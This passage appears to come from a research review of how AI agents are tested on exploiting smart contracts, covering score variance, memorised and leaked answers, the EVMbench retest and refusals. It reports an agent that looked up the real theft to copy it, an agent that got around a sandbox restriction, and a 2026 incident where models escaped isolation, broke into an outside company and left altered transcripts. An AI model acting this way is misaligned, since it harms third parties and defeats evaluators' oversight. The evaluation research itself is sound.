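|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, fixing bugs | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, fixing bugs | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, operations research | 3 | 43.9% | 13.1% |
| GLM-5.1, coding scenarios | 5 | 96.9% | 46.9% |

None of these agents could reliably repeat all its successes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hardest operations research problems at least once, but only one in every run. As in A1, tasks differed greatly in difficulty. DeepSWE solved an average of 34.4 percent of the bug-fixing tasks per run. If it had had a 34.4 percent chance of solving each task, it would have solved 88 percent at least once in five runs and 0.5 percent in all five.

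An agent's overall score can be much steadier than its results on individual tasks, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. GLM-5.1's results varied on half of the 32 combinations, yet its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, the two models' success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points over three runs, and their ranking never changed.

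Bjarnason and colleagues found more variation, with gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a set-up's best and worst runs. Scores based on fewer tasks usually vary more. If the variation per task were the same, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on their 500 tasks would become about 5.6 points on A1's 36 incidents.

Small differences in the smart contract tests are therefore weak evidence. The 0.4-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in Huang and colleagues' exploit results is too small to show which model is better. In Peng and colleagues' tests on 16 exploit tasks from EVMbench, GPT-5.2 fully solved six at the lowest of four levels of reasoning effort and three at each of the others. The researchers suggest that more reasoning may make the model overthink simple attacks, but they ran most of their set-ups only once. In A1, o3-pro's two runs also differed by three incidents, even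 though the settings were the same.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models need fewer retries. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, on diagnosing the causes of faults, with three runs per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol. But the share solved in some runs and not others fell from between 32 and 36 percent for Luna to 7 or 8 percent for Sol. In one harness, Luna's score ranged from 62 to 76 percent across runs, so comparing harnesses on a single run could easily have picked the wrong one as better.

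### One success or a typical run

The argument for any-of-k rates is that an attacker who tests exploits on a fork of the blockchain needs only one success. The attacker can also use several models, which is a reasonable defence of combining all six models' results in A1's headline figure. Twelve runs, two with each model, cost an average of about $9.32 per incident, compared with $3.59 for one run with o3-pro.

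But these costs apply only if the attacker already knows which contracts are vulnerable. If only one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw, the 12 runs on each contract cost about $9,300 per vulnerable contract, and some of those attacks will still fail. Xiao and colleagues faced this problem when testing agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, and gave each agent one run per contract instead of eight. GPT-5 found two new flaws worth $3,694 at a cost of $3,476, for a profit of $218. Eight runs per contract would have cost about $27,800, so the extra seven would have had to bring in at least $24,300 more to break even. An attacker could save money by repeating only the most promising runs, but would need a good way to recognize them.

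The per-run rate is better for comparing models and for predicting the result of a single attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that it should be a central measure of an agent's practical performance, since users want an agent to solve a problem without repeated requests. An any-of-k rate can hide large differences between models. With eight runs, models that succeed 60 percent and 90 percent of the time would both solve nearly everything. Comparing any-of-k rates is also unfair if one model gets more runs than another.

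The all-of-k rate is less directly useful here, because nobody needs to exploit the same contract eight times. Its main use is to show whether more runs would help. For a given average success rate, the lower the all-of-k rate, the more an attacker can expect to improve on that average by trying again.

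## Memorised and leaked answers

An agent tested on a past theft may succeed because it has seen the answer. This is called contamination if the answer was in the model's training data, and answer leakage if the agent finds it during the run, in the test environment or on the web. Tests on past thefts are prone to both problems because the thief's transactions stay on the blockchain permanently and security companies publish explanations of them. For the thefts in SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench, the DeFiHackLabs collection also provides working attack code publicly.

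Running the attack does not reveal whether the answer was memorised or leaked. An attack copied from the original thief compiles, runs and makes a profit on the fork, so it passes all the checks that catch invented flaws.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination from training into four types, according to what the model has seen. For a smart contract, these could be:

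- **The test item:** published code that reproduces the theft.
- **The material behind it:** an audit report that describes the flaw.
- **The outcome:** news of how the project lost its money.
- **The pattern:** earlier thefts from contracts with very similar code.

Keeping a test private prevents only the first of these. The last is partly a real skill, since attackers can use their knowledge of old flaws against new contracts. Angulo and colleagues therefore count prior knowledge as contamination only when it lets a model get its score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

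Their fifth type is leakage during the run. They audited 41 documents about AI evaluations and found none that addressed all five types, although the people classifying the documents often disagreed about when a category applied.

### An early warning from a game

In 2023, Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues at OpenZeppelin tried GPT-4 on 28 levels of Ethernaut, a game in which players attack deliberately flawed contracts. They pasted each contract into ChatGPT and asked whether it had a vulnerability. GPT-4 solved 19 of the 23 levels released before its September 2021 knowledge cutoff, but only one of the five later ones. The researchers thought published solutions to the older levels were a likely reason for the difference.

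GPT-4 succeeded on 20 of the 28 levels, but on only one of the five later ones. If its successes had fallen at random among the levels, the later five would have included one or none only about 1.5 percent of the time, which suggests a real difference between the earlier and later levels. Five levels are far too few to measure that difference, though, because one success in five is compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 1 to 72 percent.

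The result also doesn't show that memory caused the difference, because the later levels may have been harder. The procedure wasn't uniform either, because the researchers asked follow-up questions on only some levels. GPT-4 needed this help for two of its successes.

Contamination can also lower a score. Wakabayashi and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have failed some of the older levels because it had learned from incorrect solutions.

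### Looking up the theft

In the a16z crypto experiment on price manipulation, Park and Gleason gave the agent access to Etherscan so that it could fetch source code. However, Etherscan also lists transactions, including those made after the block at which each test was set. The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases, but the researchers then found that it had been looking up the real attack and using it as a reference for its own.

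They then limited Etherscan to source code and similar technical details, fixed the agent's view of the blockchain at the chosen block, and cut off the rest of the internet. With these limits, the agent succeeded in only 2 of the 20 cases. In a later run, an agent got around one of the environment's restrictions, and the researchers tightened it.

At least eight of the first ten successes were therefore not repeated after the change. One or two of these failures might be bad luck, since results vary between runs, but a fall from 10 to 2 would be very unlikely if the leak had made no difference. A 50 percent success rate was plausible for a strong agent, so a reader who saw only the scores could not have known that it was about five times too high.

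A date split, in which researchers test models only on thefts after their knowledge cutoffs, would not have prevented this. Even when a theft is too recent to be in a model's training data, its transactions are already on the chain.

Angulo and colleagues argue that leakage is a property of a particular run rather than of a benchmark. The same contracts may leak their answers in one harness but not in another, or only to an agent capable enough to look for them. A benchmark's publishers therefore can't guarantee that later results are clean, so whoever runs the test needs to read the logs. Angulo and colleagues also reject telling the agent not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the agent obeys.

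The other early tests had some protection against leaked answers. Gervais and Zhou turned off the models' optional web search, and A1's tools read the blockchain as it stood at the chosen block. EVMbench's agents have no web access, and its clean local chain contains no later transactions. CyberChainBench lets its agents connect only to approved services, but these include block explorers like Etherscan, so the protection also depends on which requests the harness allows.

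Even a well-designed environment can fail. Angulo and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into an outside company's systems. Investigators also found alterations in the transcripts, so reading them may not be enough to check what the most capable agents did.

Cutting off web access can also make an agent look less capable than it would be in practice. It stops the agent from looking up the theft it is being tested on, but also from reading about similar earlier thefts, which a real attacker could do. The ideal environment would provide everything that was public at the chosen block and nothing later, but this is harder to build than one with no web access.

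### Thefts after the knowledge cutoff

A closed environment does not stop a model from recalling answers it learned in training. OpenZeppelin raises this problem with EVMbench, whose vulnerabilities come mostly from public audits in 2024 and 2025. According to Peng and colleagues, about 36 of its 40 projects come from audit competitions that ended before August 2025, the knowledge cutoff OpenZeppelin gives for GPT-5.2. EVMbench's files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers filter the benchmark out of future training data, but this does not affect what models have already learned from the original audit reports.

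The usual remedy is to split the contracts by date. In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues used a cutoff of June 1, 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 1, 2025 for the other nine models. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of the later contracts. CyberInsider reports that there were 34 of these, a success rate of 56 percent.

This was no lower than the rate for earlier thefts. All ten models together solved 207 of the 405 contracts, so they solved at most 188 of the 371 earlier ones, or 51 percent. CyberChainBench and A1 allow similar comparisons:

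| Test | Earlier thefts | Later thefts |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, all models together | At most 51% | 56% |
| CyberChainBench, exploit task, Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.9% | 38.8% |
| CyberChainBench, detection, Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.3% | 20.9% |
| CyberChainBench, detection, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1% | 26.7% |
| A1, single runs of o3-pro and o3 | 48% | 50% |

The A1 figures are calculated from Gervais and Zhou's table of results and leave out two thefts from June 2024, the month of the two models' cutoff. The later group contains only three thefts, on which A1 succeeded in 6 of 12 runs. Those three are among nine thefts that Gervais and Zhou chose themselves, and A1 solved all nine. The 27 VERITE incidents behind A1's headline result of 63 percent all took place by 2023, before every cutoff that Gervais and Zhou list, so that result has no date control.

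In CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues compared models' scores on 455 thefts from before 2025 with their scores on 86 later ones. Detection scores were 12 to 16 percentage points lower on the later thefts, but exploit and patching scores were only 2 to 6 points lower. They suggest that public discussion of the earlier thefts helped models more with naming the flaw, which is all the detection task requires, than with writing new code.

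A simpler, partial explanation for the small fall in exploit scores is that the exploit task already gives agents the type and location of the flaw, so a model gains little by remembering them. The small fall therefore doesn't show that contamination would be harmless in a test without hints.

The six-point fall in exploit scores could easily be chance, because Opus 4.7's overall score of 42.3 percent implies that only about 85 of the 200 exploit tasks were later thefts. The model's 15-point fall in detection is much harder to explain by chance.

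SCONE-bench gave no hints, so its result is better evidence that agents can find and exploit flaws they haven't read about. But with 34 contracts, the true success rate could be from about 40 to 71 percent, so a fall of ten percentage points from the earlier rate would be easy to miss.

All these comparisons fail to separate the effect of memory from changes in the contracts. Later thefts might be harder because developers had fixed the common mistakes, or easier because more amateurs were launching tokens. Splitting the thefts by date gives a better estimate of what a model can do with unfamiliar contracts, but the gap between its results on earlier and later thefts is a poor measure of contamination.

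By 2026, limiting the test to thefts reported after every tested model's cutoff no longer lowered the best score. Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on the updated SCONE-bench of Cheng and colleagues, which used only such thefts. However, the older models that Peng and colleagues tested under stricter conditions failed on all the new thefts in that study.

### How reliable are the cutoffs?

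A date split works only if researchers know each model's cutoff date. An earlier wording of Xiao and colleagues' post, preserved in OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, gave March 2025 as the latest cutoff for all three leading models. The current version corrects this to June 2025 for Opus 4.5, which shows that even researchers working with a model's developer can start from the wrong date. Gervais and Zhou could not give a cutoff for Qwen3, one of the models in A1.

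Huang and colleagues state that all 86 thefts in their later group happened after the training cutoffs of every model they tested. However, that group begins at the start of 2025, and OpenZeppelin gives later cutoffs for two of those models, May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The training data for these two models may therefore include accounts of some thefts in the later group. If so, splitting the thefts at each model's actual cutoff might show a larger fall in performance for them.

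A few weeks can matter when the results depend on a small number of contracts. Two contracts supplied most of the revenue from SCONE-bench's later thefts, and thieves attacked one of them, WebKeyDAO, in March 2025, the month the later period begins. Peng and colleagues' rule of using only thefts after each model's release is safer, because a developer has to collect a model's training data before releasing it.

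Strict date rules leave researchers with fewer contracts, and other people have had less time to check them. The four invalid "high severity" issues that OpenZeppelin found in EVMbench all came from audits dated after August 2025. OpenZeppelin examined only that part of the benchmark, so newer entries may be no worse than older ones.

### Hiding the code or the names

Another test for contamination removes the information an agent would need to work out the answer. Gervais and Zhou did this with eight thefts from before o3-pro's cutoff that A1 had solved on a first attempt. They deleted the code inside the contracts' functions and asked the six models, twice each, to identify the vulnerability. A model that still described the real flaw had probably seen it before.

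Of the 48 pairs of model and theft, seven produced a confident match with the real flaw and three produced a reasonable guess. The matches came from only three thefts. Two of these exploited contracts that let anyone create tokens, a common mistake that a model might guess from the functions' names. The third, the 2021 theft from Uranium, is much stronger evidence of memorisation. The flaw was a mismatch between two numbers in the deleted code, yet o3-pro, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified it.

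Most of A1's simulated revenue also came from the Uranium theft, which the models had probably learned about in training. A1's headline success rate depends much less on such incidents. It falls from 17 of 27 (63 percent) to 15 of 25 (60 percent) if we leave out the two VERITE incidents with confident matches.

In two of seven cases, a model identified the flaw without the code but failed to exploit the contract in both of its normal runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with Uranium, and DeepSeek R1 did it with another of the three thefts. In the other five cases, the model that recognized the flaw also produced a working attack.

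*EvoPoC* (2026) describes a system that gives a model organized knowledge about past exploits. Without that knowledge, the model produced no working attacks on 88 contracts, which the paper treats as evidence against memorization. This result shows that the model couldn't simply write out the attacks from memory, but it could have remembered some of the flaws and needed the system's help to exploit them. The system also reproduced four thefts disclosed after May 2024, the cutoff that the paper gives for GPT-5. These cases are better evidence against memorization, but four is a very small sample.

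Gervais and Zhou describe their test as suggestive rather than definitive. A model that fails it may still have seen the theft in training, because it might recall the theft only when given the code. The test also covers only thefts that A1 solved on a first attempt, so it could not detect contamination in the others.

A less drastic test would keep the code and change whatever identifies the contract, such as its name, address and comments. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing these changes before scoring, then reporting results for both the original and altered versions. They cite earlier work in which models did well on mathematical word problems but often failed when the names or numbers changed.

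Renaming could also lower a model's score on contracts because descriptive names help it understand the code, as well as recognize it. In Schefold's experiment, descriptive wording helped models detect an undisguised theft even though the contracts were new, so memory could not explain the difference. The new names should therefore be as informative as the old ones. Even then, a model could recognize a well-known contract by the structure of its code.

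### Contracts that nobody has attacked

The cleanest test uses contracts with no known theft, because there are no attack transactions to look up and no write-ups to have memorised. Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept tokens that were being traded, had verified source code, and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a flaw the researchers knew of.

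Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, apparently the same two, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract.

Events on the live chain confirmed that both flaws were real. Four days after one was discovered, an attacker independently used it to steal about $1,000. Someone unconnected with the study rescued the money put at risk by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

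The scan is strong evidence that these agents could find and exploit flaws without having seen the answers. It is much weaker evidence of how often they could do so. Most of the 2,849 contracts probably had no profitable flaw, so the agents' two finds don't amount to a success rate of 0.07 percent. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed, though checking which of the contracts thieves exploited over the following year would give a partial count.

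GPT-5's small profit is also fragile, since missing either flaw would have turned it into a loss. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the more valuable flaw would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, compared with about $2,500 when they ran the test in October.

Researchers who need a known number of flaws can write new contracts and keep them private, but doing this on a realistic scale takes a lot of work. In a related field, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of how well agents analyze programs without their source code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours building the test around 19 private programs, which averaged 16,900 lines. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5 percent of the 262 versions the experts made from these programs. A private set of smart contracts would also need realistic markets and other contracts to interact with, since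 many real attacks depend on them.

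## Whether other researchers could repeat the results

Keeping a test's contracts private guards against memorised answers, but it stops outsiders from checking the results. Most of the early tests used public contracts, so other researchers could try to repeat them. In the most complete attempt, Peng and colleagues retested EVMbench within three weeks of its release. Their best detection score was almost the same as the original study's, but the model with the highest exploit score in that study scored much lower on exploits in the retest.

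### Three ways to repeat a study

The simplest check is to rerun the attacks that the original team saved. This requires the proofs of concept, the scoring code, the right versions of the compiler and simulator, and the blockchain's state at the chosen block, but not the model. Because execution is deterministic, a different result means that something is missing or wrong.

A second team can also repeat the whole study by having the model produce new attacks under the same conditions. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) calls this exact replication. For this, the team also needs the original model version, prompts, tools, limits and settings.

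In a differentiated replication, researchers change something on purpose, such as the model, the harness or the contracts, to see whether the conclusion still holds. Ideally, they first repeat the original conditions. Suppose an agent exploited 10 of 20 contracts in the original study and 6 of 20 in a second team's test, which used a newer model and a different harness. Nobody could tell whether the drop came from the model, the harness or chance.

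### Retesting EVMbench

Peng, Wu and Zhou, from Zhejiang University and the blockchain security company BlockSec, had two main doubts about EVMbench. Most of the contract flaws in the benchmark came from public audits, so models might have memorised them. OpenAI and its partners had also tested only 14 agent set-ups and had run nearly every model in its own developer's coding software, so the scores did not separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

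Peng and colleagues reused EVMbench's tasks, isolated environments and scoring methods, and expanded the detection test to 26 set-ups. They added newer models, ran three of the models in the open-source program OpenCode as well as in their developers' software, and varied how much reasoning the GPT models did. They also ran the exploit test on 15 of the set-ups. Coverage was still uneven, since 12 of the 26 detection set-ups used the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

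| Measure | EVMbench at release | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best detection score | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 47.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best exploit score | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 61.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score | 72.2% | 41.4% to 49.7% |
| Best detection score on 22 new thefts | Not tested | 65.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best exploit score on 22 new thefts | Not tested | 0% |

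The best detection score was therefore close to the original, with the same model in first place, but the exploit result was not repeated. GPT-5.3-Codex scored at least 22 points lower than in the original study at all four levels of reasoning effort. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and Peng and colleagues do not explain it. They sent their requests through OpenRouter instead of directly to the models' developers, and they warn that outside services may not supply exactly the model they advertise. However, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on detection through OpenRouter than in the original study, so the service cannot have lowered every score.

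Differences between set-ups within the new test are less informative. Peng and colleagues conclude that detection rankings are unstable, but 21 of their 26 set-ups scored between 20.8 and 30.8 percent, and they ran most of them only once. Finding four more of the 120 flaws would have moved a set-up from joint 14th to joint sixth. With scores this close, the rankings would probably change if the same team repeated the test, even if the models' abilities stayed the same.

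The evidence that the coding software affects the scores is also weaker than it sounds. Models did better in OpenCode than in their developers' own software in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. But a fair coin would come up heads at least five times in six about 11 percent of the time, and four of the six comparisons involved the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The software quite plausibly has an effect, but these comparisons don't establish which software is better or by how much.

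Some shifts were much larger. Gemini 3 Pro came last in detection, with 16.7 percent, but tied for fourth in exploitation, with 45.8 percent. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher in detection, with 35.0 percent, but lower in exploitation, with 32.0 percent. This is further evidence that detection scores poorly predict how well a model can attack.

Peng and colleagues also checked EVMbench's detection scoring, in which GPT-5 judges whether an agent's report describes a known flaw. They had a model write two versions of each of the 120 correct descriptions, one changed slightly and one changed so much that it became wrong. GPT-5 accepted all 120 slightly changed versions and three of the 120 incorrect ones. Two newer judge models each accepted one incorrect version. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain large differences in detection scores, although real agents' reports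 may be harder to judge than edited copies of the right answer.

### The 22 new thefts

The newer thefts all took place after mid-February 2026, and each involved a single serious flaw. At least seven of the eight agents found the flaw in six of the thefts, only one agent found it in five, and none found it in four.

Seven of the eight agents had higher detection scores on the new thefts than on EVMbench's older flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort went from 22.5 to 59.1 percent. If memorisation had greatly inflated the older scores, the agents should have done worse on the thefts, unless the new tasks were easier. They may have been, since every flaw was serious enough for a thief to have used it and the agent had to find only one. The comparison therefore doesn't support memorisation or rule it out, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of it.

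They also describe GLM-5 as rising from 25th place on EVMbench to seventh on the new thefts, but they tested only eight agents on the thefts. Among those eight, GLM-5 rose only one place, from eighth to seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second place to last, though its new score is based on only 20 thefts.

In the exploit test, five agents had up to six hours for each of the 22 thefts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents typically spent most of the time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failures, and others could not combine the loans, approvals and other steps that the attack required.

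Peng and colleagues included only thefts that people could reproduce in an isolated environment, so the tasks are less likely to have been impossible. But 22 thefts is a small sample. Even if these agents could carry out as many as 13 percent of such thefts, they might still have failed at all 22.

The result is also hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 13 of 20 thefts that took place after its knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, solved none of the 22 in the retest. The newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the test conditions and the choice of thefts. SCONE-bench counted the best of eight runs and gave the agent a very large starting balance, while the retest required the agent to prepare the tokens it needed.

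News coverage of the result left out these conditions. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) quotes a social media post by Yajin Zhou, one of the researchers and a co-founder of BlockSec, that compares EVMbench's 72 percent with the 0 percent on the new thefts. The two figures come from different contracts, tested under different rules. On the original tasks, the best exploit score fell from 72.2 to 61.1 percent, a much smaller drop. The article contains no response from OpenAI or Paradigm.

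EVMbench's own experiments better support the retest's claim that finding the flaw is not the main obstacle. According to Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5 to 76.4 percent when the agent received hints about the flawed mechanism, and to 95.8 percent when it also received hints about the grading. Hints about the mechanism therefore closed only about 14 of the 37.5 points between the agent and a perfect score. This is fairer evidence than the 0 percent result because the contracts stayed the same.

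### Disputed flaws in EVMbench's data

Repeating a test with the same data also repeats any errors in the data. OpenZeppelin (2026) looked for such errors in the part of EVMbench that models were least likely to have memorised, and disputed four of the flaws there:

- A contract supposedly let people withdraw more than their share by making overlapping withdrawals. But the transaction reverts if the person's recorded balance would fall below zero.
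- A payment contract supposedly allowed an amount to fall below zero and wrap around to a huge number. The compiler version it uses blocks this automatically.
- A signed payment voucher supposedly worked on more than one network. The signature covers the identity of the network, so it is valid on only one.
- A trader could supposedly cancel an order twice and get two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract rejects orders without one.

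So two of the four depend on arithmetic that newer compilers prevent. Automated tools in the V2E study made the same mistake. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in how people see the benchmark. But its objections concern specific lines of code, which anyone can check.

Four entries out of 120 can change a detection score by at most 3.3 percentage points. That could not overturn Claude Opus 4.6's ten-point lead in the retest, but it could reorder many of the set-ups below it.

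OpenZeppelin treats the errors as a warning about public audit data and argues that findings from competitions need expert review. But all four disputed entries concern code for Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments. OpenAI says its Tempo scenarios came from that project's own auditing process and that it added them to the flaws from competitions. The errors are therefore weak evidence about the competition data, which makes up most of the benchmark.

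OpenAI and Paradigm do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. OpenAI's page now lists 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120, but it still has its original date and does not explain the change or mention OpenZeppelin.

OpenAI probably revised the exploit scores by dropping a task, without running the models again. If each model had three runs at 24 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex originally succeeded in 52 of 72 runs and GPT-5 in 23. Removing one task that GPT-5.3-Codex had always solved and GPT-5 had never solved would leave 49 and 23 successes out of 69, or 71.0 and 33.3 percent, which match the revised scores exactly. If OpenAI did this, the dropped task is unlikely to be one of the four that OpenZeppelin considers impossible to exploit, because GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited it three times.

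In April 2026, a month after the audit, Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) still reported a commercial auditing tool's results on all 120 vulnerabilities, including the four disputed ones.

### A replication on detecting flaws

In 2026, Iuliano and colleagues repeated a 2025 study in which Chen, Su and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to look for nine types of flaw in 142 small contracts. This is a cleaner example of replication, though the models only had to detect flaws, not write or run exploits.

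The exact replication used the same version of GPT-4, the same prompts and settings, and five runs on the full set. The researchers then gave the same task to models with different internal designs. The table shows averages over the nine types of flaw. Recall is the share of real flaws that the model reported, precision is the share of its reports that were right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reported a type of flaw that a contract didn't have.

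| Model | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original study | 88% | 23% | 34% |
| GPT-4, replication | 90% | 24% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 18% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 75% | 23% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29% | 15% | 19% |
| RWKV-7 | 30% | 19% | 15% |

With the same model, the averages barely changed. GPT-4 again found most of the flaws and raised many false alarms. Results for individual types of flaw were less stable, even though each was an average over five runs. Recall for front-running flaws fell from 70 to 50 percent. For unchecked calls, where a contract ignores the failure of a call to another contract, the false-alarm rate rose from 32 to 58 percent. A second team can therefore confirm a study's overall result while reaching different conclusions about which flaws models detect well.

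Qwen behaved much like GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 raised fewer false alarms but missed about 70 percent of the flaws. Two other models got stuck repeating themselves and gave no usable answers.

Iuliano and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture, the basic design of the network, explains much of this. The evidence for that is weak, because Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite both use a design that activates only part of the network for each token, yet they behaved very differently. The models also differed in size and training data, as the researchers acknowledge. The safer conclusion is that results from one model may not apply to another, which is a reason for caution about attack tests that used only one or two models.

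### Missing models, code and blockchain state

The exact replication was possible only because OpenAI still offered the old version of GPT-4. According to Iuliano and colleagues, the company scheduled all three model versions from the original study for shutdown in 2026. Once a private model is shut down, outsiders can rerun its saved attacks but cannot measure its success rate again. Downloadable models avoid this problem, but the strongest models in the early attack tests were private. A developer may also change a model without retiring it. Peng and colleagues note that their results describe the models' behavior only between February 28 and March 8, 2026.

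Access to code varies. Peng and colleagues published their scripts and data. Cheng and colleagues released a harness and data with their updated SCONE-bench in May 2026. Gervais and Zhou published A1's prompts, the steps of its main loop, and the block numbers and contract addresses for its 36 incidents. These details are enough to build a similar system, but small differences from A1 could still affect the results.

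Zhang and colleagues reported that ReX was still unavailable in July 2026, so they could not run it alongside their own system, KASS. Instead, they compared ReX's published success rate of 50 percent with KASS's 94.23 percent on the same 104 contracts. Three of them inspected KASS's attacks by hand, but they could not inspect ReX's attacks or failures. The two studies may also have used different models, budgets and definitions of success, so KASS's 44-point lead does not come from a controlled comparison. Outsiders also cannot settle the doubts about ReX's results on real thefts without its code.

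When Gervais and Zhou began their tests, the public VERITE collection did not list which blockchain, block and contract each theft involved. They had to reconstruct these details before they could run A1. Two teams that reconstructed them differently could test different contracts under the same name.

Attacks can also be hard to replay on old blockchain state. Gervais and Zhou replayed each attack at earlier and earlier blocks to find when it first worked, and so how long the flaw had existed before the theft. They got a date for only 19 of the 36 incidents. They couldn't reliably replay the other attacks at earlier blocks because those attacks depended on outside state or on interactions with other contracts. A full record therefore has to include every contract and balance that the attack touches, not only the vulnerable contract's code.

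### Refusals

A model may also fail because it refuses the task. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write attacks without KASS, it refused for 50.96 percent of the 104 contracts and succeeded on 33.65 percent, or 68.63 percent of the 51 it attempted.

Neither figure measures GPT-5.1's ability well. The lower one, 34 percent, is correct only if the model could have exploited none of the contracts it refused, and the higher one is correct only if those contracts were no harder than the others. If the model could have exploited all of them, its true success rate would be 85 percent. The test can't narrow the range between 34 and 85 percent much further.

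Refusals can also distort comparisons between types of flaw. GPT-5.1 refused 23 of the 31 reentrancy contracts but only one of the 15 with arithmetic flaws:

| Type of flaw | Success on all contracts | Success on attempted contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 11 of 15 (73%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Reentrancy | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Leaving out refusals shrinks the gap between the two types from 60 percentage points to 29. With only eight attempts at reentrancy, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

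A refusal counts as a failure if the goal is to learn what an ordinary user could do with a model, but as missing data if the goal is to estimate the model's ability. Refusals also affect replication, because a developer can change its safety rules between two studies, and approved researchers may have different access from everyone else. A second team could then get a much lower score from a model with the same name. Peng and colleagues don't list refusals among the common failures on the new thefts, so refusals probably don't explain the 0 percent.

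### Checking A1's published numbers

Readers can find some errors without rerunning the experiments. Gervais and Zhou state that o3-pro used an average of 74 million tokens per run and cost $3.59. Their table of costs implies prices of about $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. Even at the input price, 74 million tokens would cost $1,480. The table's token counts for each execution add up to an average of about 74,000 per run, which gives the $3.59 at those prices, and the axes of the chart with it are in thousands. The word "million" is therefore almost certainly a mistake for "thousand", and the cost is right.

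They also give A1's success rate across all 432 runs as 16.8 percent, but their tables show 124 successful runs, which is 28.7 percent. No whole number of successes out of 432 rounds to 16.8 percent. They do not appear to explain either this figure or the token counts. Anyone who quotes the mistaken figure instead of adding up the table would understate A1's success rate by more than 40 percent.

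A third problem is how quickly A1 has to start. Gervais and Zhou estimate that with no delay, each model would finish before the thief 86 to 89 percent of the time. They report that after a seven-day delay, the probability falls to between 6 and 21 percent. But the first range covers only whether the run finishes in time, while the second also requires the attack to work. When both figures require a working attack, o3-pro's probability falls from 46.5 to 21.0 percent, so the delay eliminates about half of its successes rather than three quarters.

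The most consequential inconsistency concerns whether scanning is profitable. Gervais and Zhou write that scanning with o3-pro would remain profitable after a 30-day delay even if only one contract in 1,000 were vulnerable. Their model caps the average revenue from an attack at $20,000, which is $20 per contract scanned at that rate. o3-pro has a 21 percent chance of success after seven days, so the expected revenue is at most $4.20 per scan. Each scan costs at least $6 ($3 in overhead and $3 for the run), so scanning would already lose money after a week. The caption to their chart instead gives a rate of six vulnerable contracts in 1,000 for the 30-day delay. That rate is much more plausible, because it would raise the maximum expected revenue after seven days to about $25 per scan.

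## How to design a trustworthy evaluation

A careful team could avoid most of the problems in the early tests with modest extra effort. Suppose a team wants to test one agent on contracts that thieves recently exploited. General guidance on testing AI can help, but the team has to adapt it. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Agents are outside its main scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

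### Choosing the question and the contracts

The guide tells evaluators to decide why they are running a test before they choose one, and to define in advance what they are measuring. Three common questions about attacks on contracts need different designs:

- **What could an attacker with retries achieve?** The team improves the agent's instructions as far as it can, sets a budget, and counts a contract as solved if any run succeeds.
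- **How dependable is one attempt?** The team fixes the agent's set-up, runs it several times on each contract, and reports the share of runs that succeed.
- **Which model is better?** Both models attack the same contracts the same number of times, and the team compares them contract by contract.

The sample evaluation measures how often a single 60-minute run produces a profitable attack on a contract exploited in a recent theft. The same runs could also give an any-of-k rate, the share of contracts for which at least one of k runs succeeds, so naming the main measure in advance stops the team from choosing whichever number looks best.

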